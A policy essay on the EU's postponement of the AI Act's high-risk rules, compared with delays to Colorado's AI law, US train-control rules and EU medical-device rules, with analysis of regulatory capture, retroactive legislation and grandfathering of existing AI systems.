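The 2024 text of the AI Act gave providers of hiring tools and other sensitive systems two years to prepare, until 2 August 2026. Most providers expected to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's general requirements. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they fell more than a year behind.

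Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national bodies that would enforce the Act, and the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the law that postponed the rules, says in its preamble that the late standards and late national arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

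Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate blames standards too much. The rules could legally have applied without standards, because companies can prove compliance in other ways. But the rules could not work without national authorities to enforce them, so Caroli considers governments' delay in getting those authorities ready the bigger cause.

Industry had meanwhile been campaigning for a pause. On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time in August. In September, Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had strongly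 influenced the Commission's economic plans, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November.

The proposal belonged to a wider effort to cut regulation. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, national leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission has proposed ten packages of simplifying laws since February 2025, in areas from farming to chemicals. The political pressure to relax the Act therefore began before anyone had missed the deadline for the standards.

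### From flexible dates to fixed ones

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission at first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt itself) or guidelines, rather than setting a fixed delay. Once the Commission confirmed that these were available, providers of hiring tools and other sensitive systems would have six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have twelve. If it never confirmed this, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

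Under that plan, the company behind the CV-ranking tool would not have known its deadline until six months beforehand. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the rules for hiring tools would have applied from 1 September, two months before the tool's planned launch. The tool would have been exempt if the Commission had waited until July, because the rules would then have applied only from December, after the launch. The Commission would also have been deciding whether its own guidelines were good enough.

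Legislators kept the two final dates but stopped tying the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards. Members of the European Parliament wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the rules for hiring tools will start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready months earlier or are still unfinished, unless legislators postpone the rules again.

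The law passed through Parliament in four votes. The committee results in the table come from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026), and the results for the whole Parliament come from Parliament's announcements.

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | Parliament's committees adopt a draft position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
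| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June 2026 | Committees approve the deal that negotiators reached on 7 May | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament gives final approval | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The Council, which represents national governments, adopted the law on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July and that it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The law took effect six days before the old deadline.

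Support in Parliament fell from 89% of those voting in March to 65% in June, and nearly all of the lost support became abstentions. The timing may have contributed to this shift. By June, members who disliked other parts of the package could not reject it without letting the high-risk rules start within weeks, before many authorities were ready.

European Parliament Research reports that the two members who steered the law through Parliament gave different reasons for it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed legal certainty and said that the Act's structure would survive. A delay could serve both aims, so we can't tell from the law's text which one motivated it.

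Governments and the Commission also had reasons to want more time. The amended Act gives national governments another year, until August 2027, to open regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. Legislators told the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit with other product laws, and to decide by 2 August where those laws already give enough protection. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about both deadlines. It argued that finishing a year before the rules apply to regulated products could make the guidelines less reliable. But manufacturers need time to redesign products after reading the guidelines, and late guidance is one of the problems the delay was meant to solve.

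### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in sensitive decisions, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They couldn't agree on revisions in the spring of 2025 or at a special session that August, so they moved the date to 30 June 2026.

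On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, the state replaced the law with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower than the old one, which the state never implemented. The new law drops the general duty to use reasonable care and instead requires employers to tell applicants when an automated tool will help decide about them. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, an employer must explain the tool's role and how to ask for a human review. These details come from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

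These duties arise each time an employer makes a decision, so an employer in Denver could not avoid them by using a CV-ranking tool that went on sale years ago. Colorado's delays postponed applicants' protection by eleven months but, unlike the EU's delay, did not permanently exempt a class of products.

Legislators can also postpone a law for reasons unrelated to technical readiness, as Colorado's did with the state's 2024 AI act. The act didn't depend on unfinished standards, since it gave some legal protection to companies that followed a risk-management framework the US standards institute NIST had published in 2023. The two sides disagreed about what the law should require, and each new date gave them more time to argue.

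The latest date is not entirely secure either. In April 2026, xAI, which had already sued California, sued Colorado over the original act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, although the state had already repealed the law xAI challenged.

The attorney general published draft rules for the new law in August, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. For the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules are published (Crenshaw, 2026). If the final rules came out in December 2026, companies would have until at least December 2027. As alternatives, the Chamber suggested a grace period or staged dates, with the most important duties first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer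 Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology companies, banks and others. At the same hearing, the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules.

The attorney general kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding and that companies can't plan around it. That complaint is fair, and it applies equally to applicants who want to know when the law will really protect them. Until 2030, the law also gives a company that breaks it 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

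The start date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November. The legislature's next regular session begins in January, so legislators would need a special session to move the date before it arrives. Whether the attorney general can enforce the law from the start date depends partly on the xAI case.

### Train brakes

A longer-running example is an American rail safety law from 2008. On 12 September that year, a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress required railways to install positive train control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or takes a curve too fast. The rule covered existing lines and locomotives that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals, and railways had until the end of 2015 to comply.

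Almost no railways met the deadline for installing positive train control (PTC). Six months after it passed, the Federal Railroad Administration reported that PTC was active on 9% of freight route miles and 22% of passenger train miles. Some of the reasons were outside the railways' control. Each company's locomotives had to work with other companies' tracks, which meant developing much of the equipment from scratch, and commuter railways struggled to find the money. In 2013, the federal communications regulator also told railways to stop putting up thousands of radio poles while it worked out how to protect historic and tribal sites, which took about a year.

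The railways also had a strong bargaining position. In autumn 2015, large freight companies warned that they would stop carrying passenger trains and toxic chemicals on unequipped lines rather than break the law. Congress gave way in October and moved the deadline to the end of 2018.

However, a railway could get up to two more years, until the end of 2020, only if by the end of 2018 it had installed all the hardware, acquired the radio frequencies and trained its staff. By then it also had to be running the system on part of its network, which for the largest railways meant more than half. Railways had to report their progress, and the regulator could fine those that missed their yearly targets.

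Only four of the 41 railways had finished by the end of 2018, but the others had done enough to qualify for more time. In December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of track that required it, five years after the original deadline. During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit, and three passengers died. Investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented the crash.

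### Medical devices

The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, after a French company was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Many devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules could keep selling their devices, but had to obtain new certificates by 26 May 2024 at the latest.

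By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. There were too few notified bodies, and many manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files. Hospitals feared losing devices they relied on, particularly specialised ones for children that earn manufacturers little money.

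In March 2023, legislators moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by September 2024. The manufacturer also needed a quality management system that met the new rules, and could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Devices that posed an unacceptable risk were not eligible.

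The conditions got manufacturers to act, and applications more than doubled. It is too early to say whether the extension worked, because the first of the new deadlines is still a year away. Meanwhile, the Commission has proposed revising the rules themselves, so manufacturers may again wonder whether the requirements they are preparing for will last.

| | Positive train control | Older medical devices | High-risk AI in sensitive uses |
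|---|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | End of 2015 | May 2024 | August 2026 |
| Readiness | Active on 9% of freight route miles six months later | 1,990 new certificates nineteen months before | Standards unfinished and many national authorities not in place |
| What companies had to do to get more time | Install equipment, train staff and start using the system | Apply, sign an agreement and keep the design stable | Nothing |
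| Outcome | Complete in December 2020 | Many more applications; deadlines now at the end of 2027 and 2028 | Rules due in December 2027 |

The EU's AI extension is the only one of the three without conditions. A provider can't apply for certification against a standard that doesn't exist, but the provider of a hiring tool could have registered it, started keeping logs or tested it for bias while waiting. Legislators asked for none of this in return for the extra time.

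### The theory of regulatory capture

Congressional investigators accused the FAA of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because they can offer politicians votes and money in return. An industry with a lot at stake will organise to get what it wants, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

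Stigler tested the idea on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers used them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from competition by road. The limits were tighter where trucks threatened a powerful railway.

Almost any rule an industry likes can seem to confirm the theory of regulatory capture, and a sensible delay may look the same as one won through industry influence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under their test, anyone alleging capture should first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the change and plausibly caused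 it.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. An industry can use its influence to keep competitors out or to dismantle rules, and they call the second corrosive capture. If industry captured the EU's high-risk rules, the capture was corrosive and probably weak, since most of the rules remain.

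### Does the EU's delay meet the test?

Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl counted 146 meetings between the technology industry and senior Commission officials in the first half of 2025, with AI the most common subject. They counted another 232 with members of the European Parliament, for a total of about three meetings every working day. They put the industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier.

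These figures are good evidence that companies had access to officials and wanted to influence them, but much weaker evidence that this caused the extensions. They cover all digital policy, and a count of meetings can't show what officials would have done without those meetings. The Commission's change of position between July and November 2025 is more suggestive, because industry had asked for a pause and then got one. But the standards bodies were also falling further behind during those months, and the August deadline for naming national authorities had passed. The Commission would probably have needed some delay even if no company had asked for it.

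Industry has some influence even over the missing standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. There is no good evidence that they stalled on purpose, and writing a standard is slow work that many participants do unpaid. Still, legislators should be careful about extending deadlines because of a delay that the companies who benefit can influence.

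*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and six other groups, focuses more on how the Commission prepared the law. The Commission relied on "reality check" discussions with industry, made little use of the advisory forum that the Act provides for, and did not thoroughly assess the effects. The groups also describe how intense pressure from industry and the German government succeeded in taking machinery out of the Act's main system. They fear that companies will now treat the years before an adopted law takes effect as a second chance to defeat it.

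However, industry did not get several of the changes it requested. It wanted a two-year pause that included general-purpose models, but the duties for those models started on time. EDRi acknowledges that legislators refused to move many more regulated products out of the Act. Legislators also kept a public register of systems that providers have decided are not high-risk, which the Commission had proposed to drop, although providers can now put less information in it.

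The strongest evidence for capture is the wider exemption. Legislators could have postponed the duties and left the exemption's cut-off at August 2026, so that a hiring tool launched in 2027 would have had until December 2027 to comply. Instead they moved both dates, which exempts that tool permanently. Missing standards can explain a sixteen-month delay, but not an exemption that continues after the standards exist.

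This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The legislators may have wanted to avoid a confusing period in which new products had no duties yet but soon would, and the official reason was legal certainty. On the present evidence, unreadiness is enough to explain a delay, but not the unconditional and permanent benefits that came with it, for which capture is a plausible explanation.

### Too little, or a reward for waiting?

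Some critics of the Act agree with the aim of the delay but think it solved very little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main faults lie in its design. The same standards have to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so one that suits a hospital may be nearly useless to a school. Few notified bodies are competent to check a product under several laws at once. Start-ups may remain unsure which assessments they need, and the delay only gives them "more time to remain uncertain". Raposo adds that complicated rules favour companies that can afford lawyers to interpret them. Business groups that wanted more products exempted from the Act would agree that the amendment didn't go far enough.

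EDRi and its partners draw the opposite conclusion from the same unfinished standards. They argue that companies have to prepare for the rules in any case, so the Commission should have offered timely guidance and compliance tools, and governments should have funded their authorities properly. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, described the Commission's wider digital package as deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of big technology companies.

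The complaint that delay rewards laggards is well founded, and the size of the reward depends mostly on the exemption for tools launched before the cut-off. Suppose two companies planned to launch hiring tools in October 2026. The first spent €170,000 on compliance in advance, while the second did nothing and hoped for a postponement. If legislators had only moved the duties, the second company would have had to spend the same sum fourteen months later, and at 5% interest, waiting would have earned it about €10,000. Because legislators also moved the cut-off, it saves the whole €170,000 as long as it doesn't significantly change its tool. The truckers who successfully sued California over relaxed deadlines had a similar grievance.

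The first company's spending probably did make its tool fairer and better documented, and a cautious employer might pay more for that. Next time, though, its managers will remember that the other company did better overall.

### Telling capture from unreadiness

Lobbying and real gaps in readiness usually occur together, so the terms of an extension and what happens after it are better evidence of why it was granted than the number of lobbying meetings beforehand.

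| What to look at | Points to unreadiness | Points to capture | The EU so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which duties change | Only those that need the missing standards or authorities | Also those that companies could already meet | Mostly the high-risk rules, but legislators also softened the duty to train staff in using AI |
| Conditions | Companies must show progress to get more time | Every company gets more time, whatever it has done | No conditions |
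| Length of the benefit | It ends when the missing pieces arrive | It continues afterwards | Providers that launch before the new cut-off can stay exempt |
| Work on the missing pieces | Governments add staff, money and deadlines | Little changes | The Commission has new deadlines for guidance, which it opposed |
| Requests once the standards are ready | Companies stop asking for delay | Companies find a new reason for it | Unknown until the standards are finished |

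The reaction of well-prepared companies is also evidence of whether a delay was needed. Companies that had finished everything except the parts that depended on the standards would have reason to support it. If well-prepared companies oppose the delay, as California's truckers did, compliance was probably possible and the delay mostly helped their competitors.

The last row of the table should become the most useful in 2027. If CEN and CENELEC finish the main standards by that summer and providers still ask for another postponement, not being ready will be a much weaker excuse than it was in 2025. If the standards are still incomplete that autumn, a second request would be easier to justify, and the Commission and national governments would deserve much of the blame.

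## Is it lawful and fair to change the rules for systems already built?

Companies that ask for a delay or an exemption often argue that changing the rules for products they built under the old ones would be unlawful, or at least unfair. The legal argument is usually weak if the new duty applies only to the future. The fairness argument depends more on the case, because relief for a company leaves someone else to bear the cost or the danger.

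### American limits on retroactive laws

In *Landgraf*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply a new right to damages to harassment that occurred before the law was passed, because Congress had not clearly required it. When Congress clearly makes a civil law retroactive, courts usually apply it that way, since the Court called the constitutional obstacles to such laws "now modest".

Retroactive punishment faces greater obstacles. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and the Supreme Court warned that imposing punitive damages for past conduct would raise a "serious constitutional question". The AI LEAD bill in the Senate expressly covers earlier harm and conduct, so it would probably be clear enough to apply retroactively. But a developer punished under it for an old design choice would have good grounds to appeal.

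*Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) concerned a law that reached much further into the past. Congress had required coal companies to pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, including some who had left the industry before the law passed. Twenty-two companies sued, arguing that their conduct had been legal and that they had not fully known the danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that upsetting settled expectations does not by itself make a law unlawful. But it said the retroactive part needed its own justification. The Court doubted that deterrence or blame was enough, but accepted that companies that had profited from the miners' work could fairly share the cost of their illness. A law that made AI developers pay for harm from old models would be easier to defend on that basis than as punishment or deterrence.

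In 1984, the Court also upheld a charge on employers who had left certain pension schemes up to five months before the law imposing it was enacted. Congress had backdated the charge to stop employers from avoiding it by leaving during the debate. This ruling would support an American law that exempted only AI systems launched before its bill was introduced.

The company won in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern had stopped mining coal in 1965, but a 1992 law made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had once worked for it, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Four justices considered this an unconstitutional taking of property. They objected that the law imposed severe retroactive liability on a few companies that could not have foreseen it, far out of proportion to their past involvement. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that the law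 was unconstitutional, but relied on due process, which protects people from arbitrary laws.

The four dissenters agreed with Kennedy that due process was the right test. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the law passed it, since Eastern had benefited from the miners' labour and helped lead them to expect lifelong care. Because no single line of reasoning won a majority, the case is an uncertain precedent. It would help a company that left the AI business in 2024 and received a large bill in 2035 for harm nobody could have predicted, but it offers little to one that is still selling the product and has two years to fix it.

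### When does a rule take property?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the government seizes nothing. To decide whether it does, courts usually apply the test from the Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic damage to the owner, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

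New York had refused to allow a 50-storey office building above Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. The Court upheld the refusal because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return from it, despite losing a valuable opportunity to build.

Owners have lost in court under harsher rules. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas before the state banned alcohol. The ban cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500, but the US Supreme Court held in 1887 that Kansas owed him nothing. In 1992, the Court added that an owner of goods for sale should know that new regulation might make them "economically worthless". An AI provider forced to withdraw a dangerous product would therefore probably struggle to win compensation.

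Rules that force a company to reveal secrets are more open to challenge as takings of property. xAI argues that California's training-data law, AB 2013, takes its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, applies the *Penn Central* factors and doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much of value. xAI also had little reason to expect that a new industry would stay unregulated. But Hattingh finds the law harder to defend for models released since 2022. California can usually treat disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that has already released its model can't refuse that condition.

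The federal judge who declined to suspend the law in March 2026 found xAI's claim too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. It appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Developers must publish the summaries in the meantime.

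xAI came closer to winning with its argument about free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" of success. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that the company's reasoning could also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The same appeals court recently let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but paused duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. This danger to disclosure laws has little to do with retroactivity. A court that rejects a disclosure duty as compelled speech would probably reject it for new models too.

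### What EU law allows

EU courts apply a new law immediately to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one, unless the new law provides otherwise, and this starting point favours legislators. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a Polish language assistant at a German university had signed a fixed-term contract before an agreement between Poland and the EU banned discrimination in working conditions. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban because her contract was still running when the agreement took effect. An AI system supplied in 2027 and still ranking applicants in 2031 is in much the same position if a new law takes effect in between.

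A law that takes effect from a date before its publication is much harder to justify. In *Racke* (1979), the Court held that legislators may backdate a law only exceptionally, when the law's purpose requires it and they respect people's legitimate expectations.

To claim a legitimate expectation that the law will stay the same, a company generally needs a specific assurance from the authorities. The claim fails if a careful business would have foreseen the change. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new milk quotas depended on how much farmers had sold during the period when he was selling none. He won because the authorities had encouraged him to stop and then penalised him for stopping.

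Few AI providers could make a similar argument, because the EU exempts older hiring tools but never asked anyone to build one. Even an exemption with a promised end date may be withdrawn early. Germany had exempted certain biofuels from tax until the end of 2009, then withdrew the exemption at the start of 2007. In *Plantanol* (2009), the Court held that EU law did not automatically forbid this and left the German court to decide whether a prudent trader could have foreseen the change. The exemption in Article 111 of the AI Act has no promised end date, so legislators could probably end it for the future if they gave reasonable notice. A provider that had left its design unchanged for years to stay exempt would have a better claim to extra time than to a permanent exemption.

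### How the GDPR treated existing data processing

The EU has already applied a demanding technology law to systems in use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entered into force on 24 May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Under its preamble, companies were to bring processing already under way into line within those two years. A bank that had built a customer database in 2010, for example, could not keep using it under the old rules.

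Legislators did not exempt old systems, but they let companies keep arrangements that were already good enough. Companies did not have to ask for consent again if people had originally given it in a way that met the new standard. Data protection authorities also advised that older high-risk processing needed a formal impact assessment only if its risks had changed.

The deadline was not postponed. Campaigners complained about Google within days of it, and in January 2019 the French authority fined the company €50 million for failing to explain its personalised advertising clearly or get valid consent for it.

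Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps. The number of new apps then fell by half. A rule that treats old and new products alike removes the advantage of being old, but it can still push existing products off the market and deter new ones.

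The GDPR is a strong legal precedent for an AI deadline, but weaker evidence that providers could technically meet one. A company can delete a customer's record or write a new privacy notice, but it may be unable to reconstruct a model's training data. Legislators would need something like the GDPR's rule on earlier consent, such as a provision accepting test results from providers that can't produce the original records.

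### Which AI duties are safe?

| Duty on an existing system | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test it, monitor it and report incidents from a future date | Low | The duty concerns future conduct |
| Add safeguards by a deadline or leave the market | Low with reasonable notice | The provider can choose how to respond |
| Stop supplying a dangerous system immediately | Low if the evidence is good and the provider can appeal | Protecting the public usually outweighs the owner's loss |
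| Publish details of past training | Medium in the US, lower in the EU | The duty may reveal trade secrets, and American courts may treat it as compelled speech |
| End an exemption before a promised date | Medium in the EU | Providers may have relied on a specific assurance |
| Pay for harm that happened before the law | High | Legislators must state this clearly and justify it separately |
| Punish conduct that was legal at the time | Very high | Both legal systems forbid retroactive criminal penalties |

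AB 2013 is harder to classify than most forward-looking duties because, according to PPC Land, it covers even models no longer in regular use. A developer may therefore not be able to avoid it by withdrawing an old model.

### Should companies get relief?

A lawful rule can still be unfair. Companies invest based on current law, and a change can turn a good investment into a stranded asset, one that loses its value early because rules or markets change. Investors who fear this will happen often may demand higher returns or put their money elsewhere. The loss may also fall on people who had no say in the product's design, such as a clinic that bought a scanner in good faith.

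Lawyers and economists worked through these arguments mostly in debates about tax. Graetz (1977), in *Legal Transitions*, challenged the older view that legislators who repeal a tax break should let people who already benefit keep it. Shaviro, in *When disadvantageous changes in tax rules are introduced*, summarises the critique that it is circular to say investors deserve protection because they relied on the law. They could reasonably rely on it only if they had reason to think it would not change, and laws change all the time. Exemptions can also produce windfalls. If repealing a tax break leads to fewer new houses, the old ones that keep it become more valuable, as the old machines did in Stavins's model.

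Governments don't normally compensate a company when a rival invents something better, and Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk of a new law is in many respects similar. Shielding companies from that risk encourages them to invest in whatever is likely to be restricted.

Suppose a company can build one of two hiring tools, each costing €1 million. The riskier tool returns €1.3 million if the law stays the same and nothing if legislators ban it, and the company thinks there is a 30% chance of a ban. The safer tool returns €1.1 million either way. Without an exemption or compensation, the riskier tool's expected return is 0.7 × €1.3 million = €910,000, so the company builds the safer one. If legislators always exempt existing tools or fully compensate their owners, the riskier tool returns €1.3 million with or without a ban, so the company builds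 that one instead.

This is a good reason not to promise relief in advance, but it holds only if the company can foresee the restriction and the restriction is wise. Shaviro largely agrees with Graetz and Kaplow, but in *When Rules Change* (2000) he stresses that making investors anticipate new laws is useful only if the laws are improvements. If legislators were likely to ban a harmless technique after a scandal, fear of the ban would discourage good products too.

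The legal scholar Saul Levmore suggested that occasional surprise taxes on past activity could raise money without distorting behaviour, since nobody can change what they have already done. Logue's *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* (1996) rejects this approach for certain tax changes and argues for guaranteed exemptions instead. The case for an exemption is strongest when a government has invited the investment. If a health ministry subsidised hospitals to buy a diagnostic tool in 2027, it would be unfair to make them replace it at their own expense in 2028.

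A company has a stronger objection to new rules if it could not have foreseen them when it launched its system. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with hiring tools on its list of high-risk uses. A company that launched such a tool in 2019 can fairly say it had little warning, while one that launches in November 2027 will have had more than six years' notice.

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) gives a different reason for exemptions, based on what companies have already done to comply. Changing an existing product costs money, and the benefit is only the improvement on its current safety. He concludes that it is sometimes better to leave older products alone.

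Suppose a hiring tool with no safeguards wrongly rejects 100 applicants a year. A first standard reduces that to 20, and a stricter one adopted later reduces it to 15. Building a new tool to the stricter standard prevents 85 wrongful rejections a year. Upgrading a tool that already meets the first standard prevents only five, perhaps at the same cost. Shavell's argument supports exempting that older tool from the stricter standard. It gives much less support to the EU's exemption from its first AI rules, because many of the exempt tools never had to meet an earlier standard designed for AI.

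### Paying coal companies to close

Governments sometimes compensate owners instead of exempting them. In 2020, Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. It set aside €4.35 billion for the owners of plants burning lignite, a particularly dirty coal, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG.

Owners of hard-coal plants had to bid against each other for payments to close. In the first auction, in December 2020, the winners received €317 million for 4.8 gigawatts of capacity, or about €66,000 per megawatt. One winner was Vattenfall, whose Moorburg plant in Hamburg had opened only in 2015 and cost roughly €3 billion. At the average price, the 1,600-megawatt plant would have earned about €106 million, less than 4% of its construction cost. Vattenfall accepted because the plant was losing money. The maximum allowed bid fell in later rounds, and owners who waited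 risked compulsory closure without payment.

The auction made owners reveal how little they would accept. The lignite companies instead negotiated with the government, and the European Commission opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that the payments were as low as possible. The Commission approved RWE's share in December 2023. An AI developer negotiating compensation would likewise have a strong incentive to present an optimistic sales forecast, which officials would find hard to check.

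Germany was closing plants that had operated legally for years because national policy had changed. Compensation is much harder to justify when an authority removes a dangerous product. The FAA paid airlines nothing for grounding the 737 MAX, but Boeing compensated many of them because its design had caused the problem.

### What would withdrawing a model cost?

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model and plans to sell access to it for 18 months. The model brings in $10 million a month and costs $3 million to run, which leaves $7 million a month. At the end of month 9, a new rule requires the developer either to withdraw the model or to add a safeguard that costs $500,000 a month (5% of revenue). The table leaves out interest.

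| What happens | Earnings after running costs | Result after the $100 million development cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $126 million | Profit of $26 million |
| Safeguard from the end of month 9 | $121.5 million | Profit of $21.5 million |
| Withdrawal at the end of month 15 | $105 million | Profit of $5 million |
| Withdrawal at the end of month 9 | $63 million | Loss of $37 million |

Immediate withdrawal costs the developer $63 million in lost earnings, fourteen times the $4.5 million cost of the safeguard. The developer might also point out that, halfway through the model's life, it has not yet recovered $50 million of the development cost on its books. Adding this to the $63 million would count the same loss twice, because the future earnings were supposed to pay back that $50 million.

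The loss to society is probably smaller than the developer's. Many customers would move to a competitor, so part of the developer's loss would be another company's gain. If the developer had a compliant successor ready and 80% of its customers switched to it on the same terms, the developer's loss would fall to $12.6 million.

The length of notice also makes a large difference. If the rule gave the developer nine months from the end of month 9, the model would reach its planned retirement. Withdrawal would then cost nothing, but it wouldn't protect anyone from that model. If the danger were serious, the authority could require the safeguard immediately and reserve withdrawal for cases where the safeguard isn't good enough.

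### Chips, data centres and customers

Developers spend far more on chips and data centres than on any one model, but they can still use that equipment if a rule forces them to withdraw the model. The same chips can run its successor the next day or serve other companies. By contrast, an owner forced to scrap a coal plant or an old diesel truck loses a physical asset that may have no other use. A cap on computing power or a ban on a whole class of AI services would threaten investors in a data centre more than the withdrawal of one model. A legislator told that a withdrawal rule threatens a $10 billion investment should ask how much of the money went on equipment that has other uses.

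Deployers that have built products on the model are in a worse position. Suppose 200 companies have each spent $100,000 adapting their software to it, and moving to another model means repeating 40% of the work. Withdrawal would cost them $8 million in total, even if they lost no sales. A safeguard might require only $5,000 of testing each, or $1 million in total. With the developer's losses included, withdrawal would cost $71 million and the safeguard $5.5 million. To be worth the extra $65.5 million, withdrawal would have to prevent at least $7.3 million more harm a month than the safeguard over the remaining nine months. That threshold would be lower if competitors picked up the lost sales.

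These customers have a stronger claim to relief than the developer, because they did not design the model and may have had no way to inspect it. Most of them need time more than money. The company behind the CV-ranking tool could test a replacement model in a few months, but not immediately. Except in an emergency, legislators could give deployers a short period to switch models while closing the old one to new customers. They could also make the developer pay for the switch if it had concealed the defect, so that small businesses wouldn't have to sue to recover the cost.

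## What makes a future deadline credible enough to invest for?

Several years' notice makes a duty on existing systems cheaper to meet and easier to defend in court, but only if companies use the time to prepare. A provider that has watched the EU postpone its high-risk rules may prefer to wait and see whether legislators postpone them again, which they probably will if enough providers wait.

### Why governments go back on good policies

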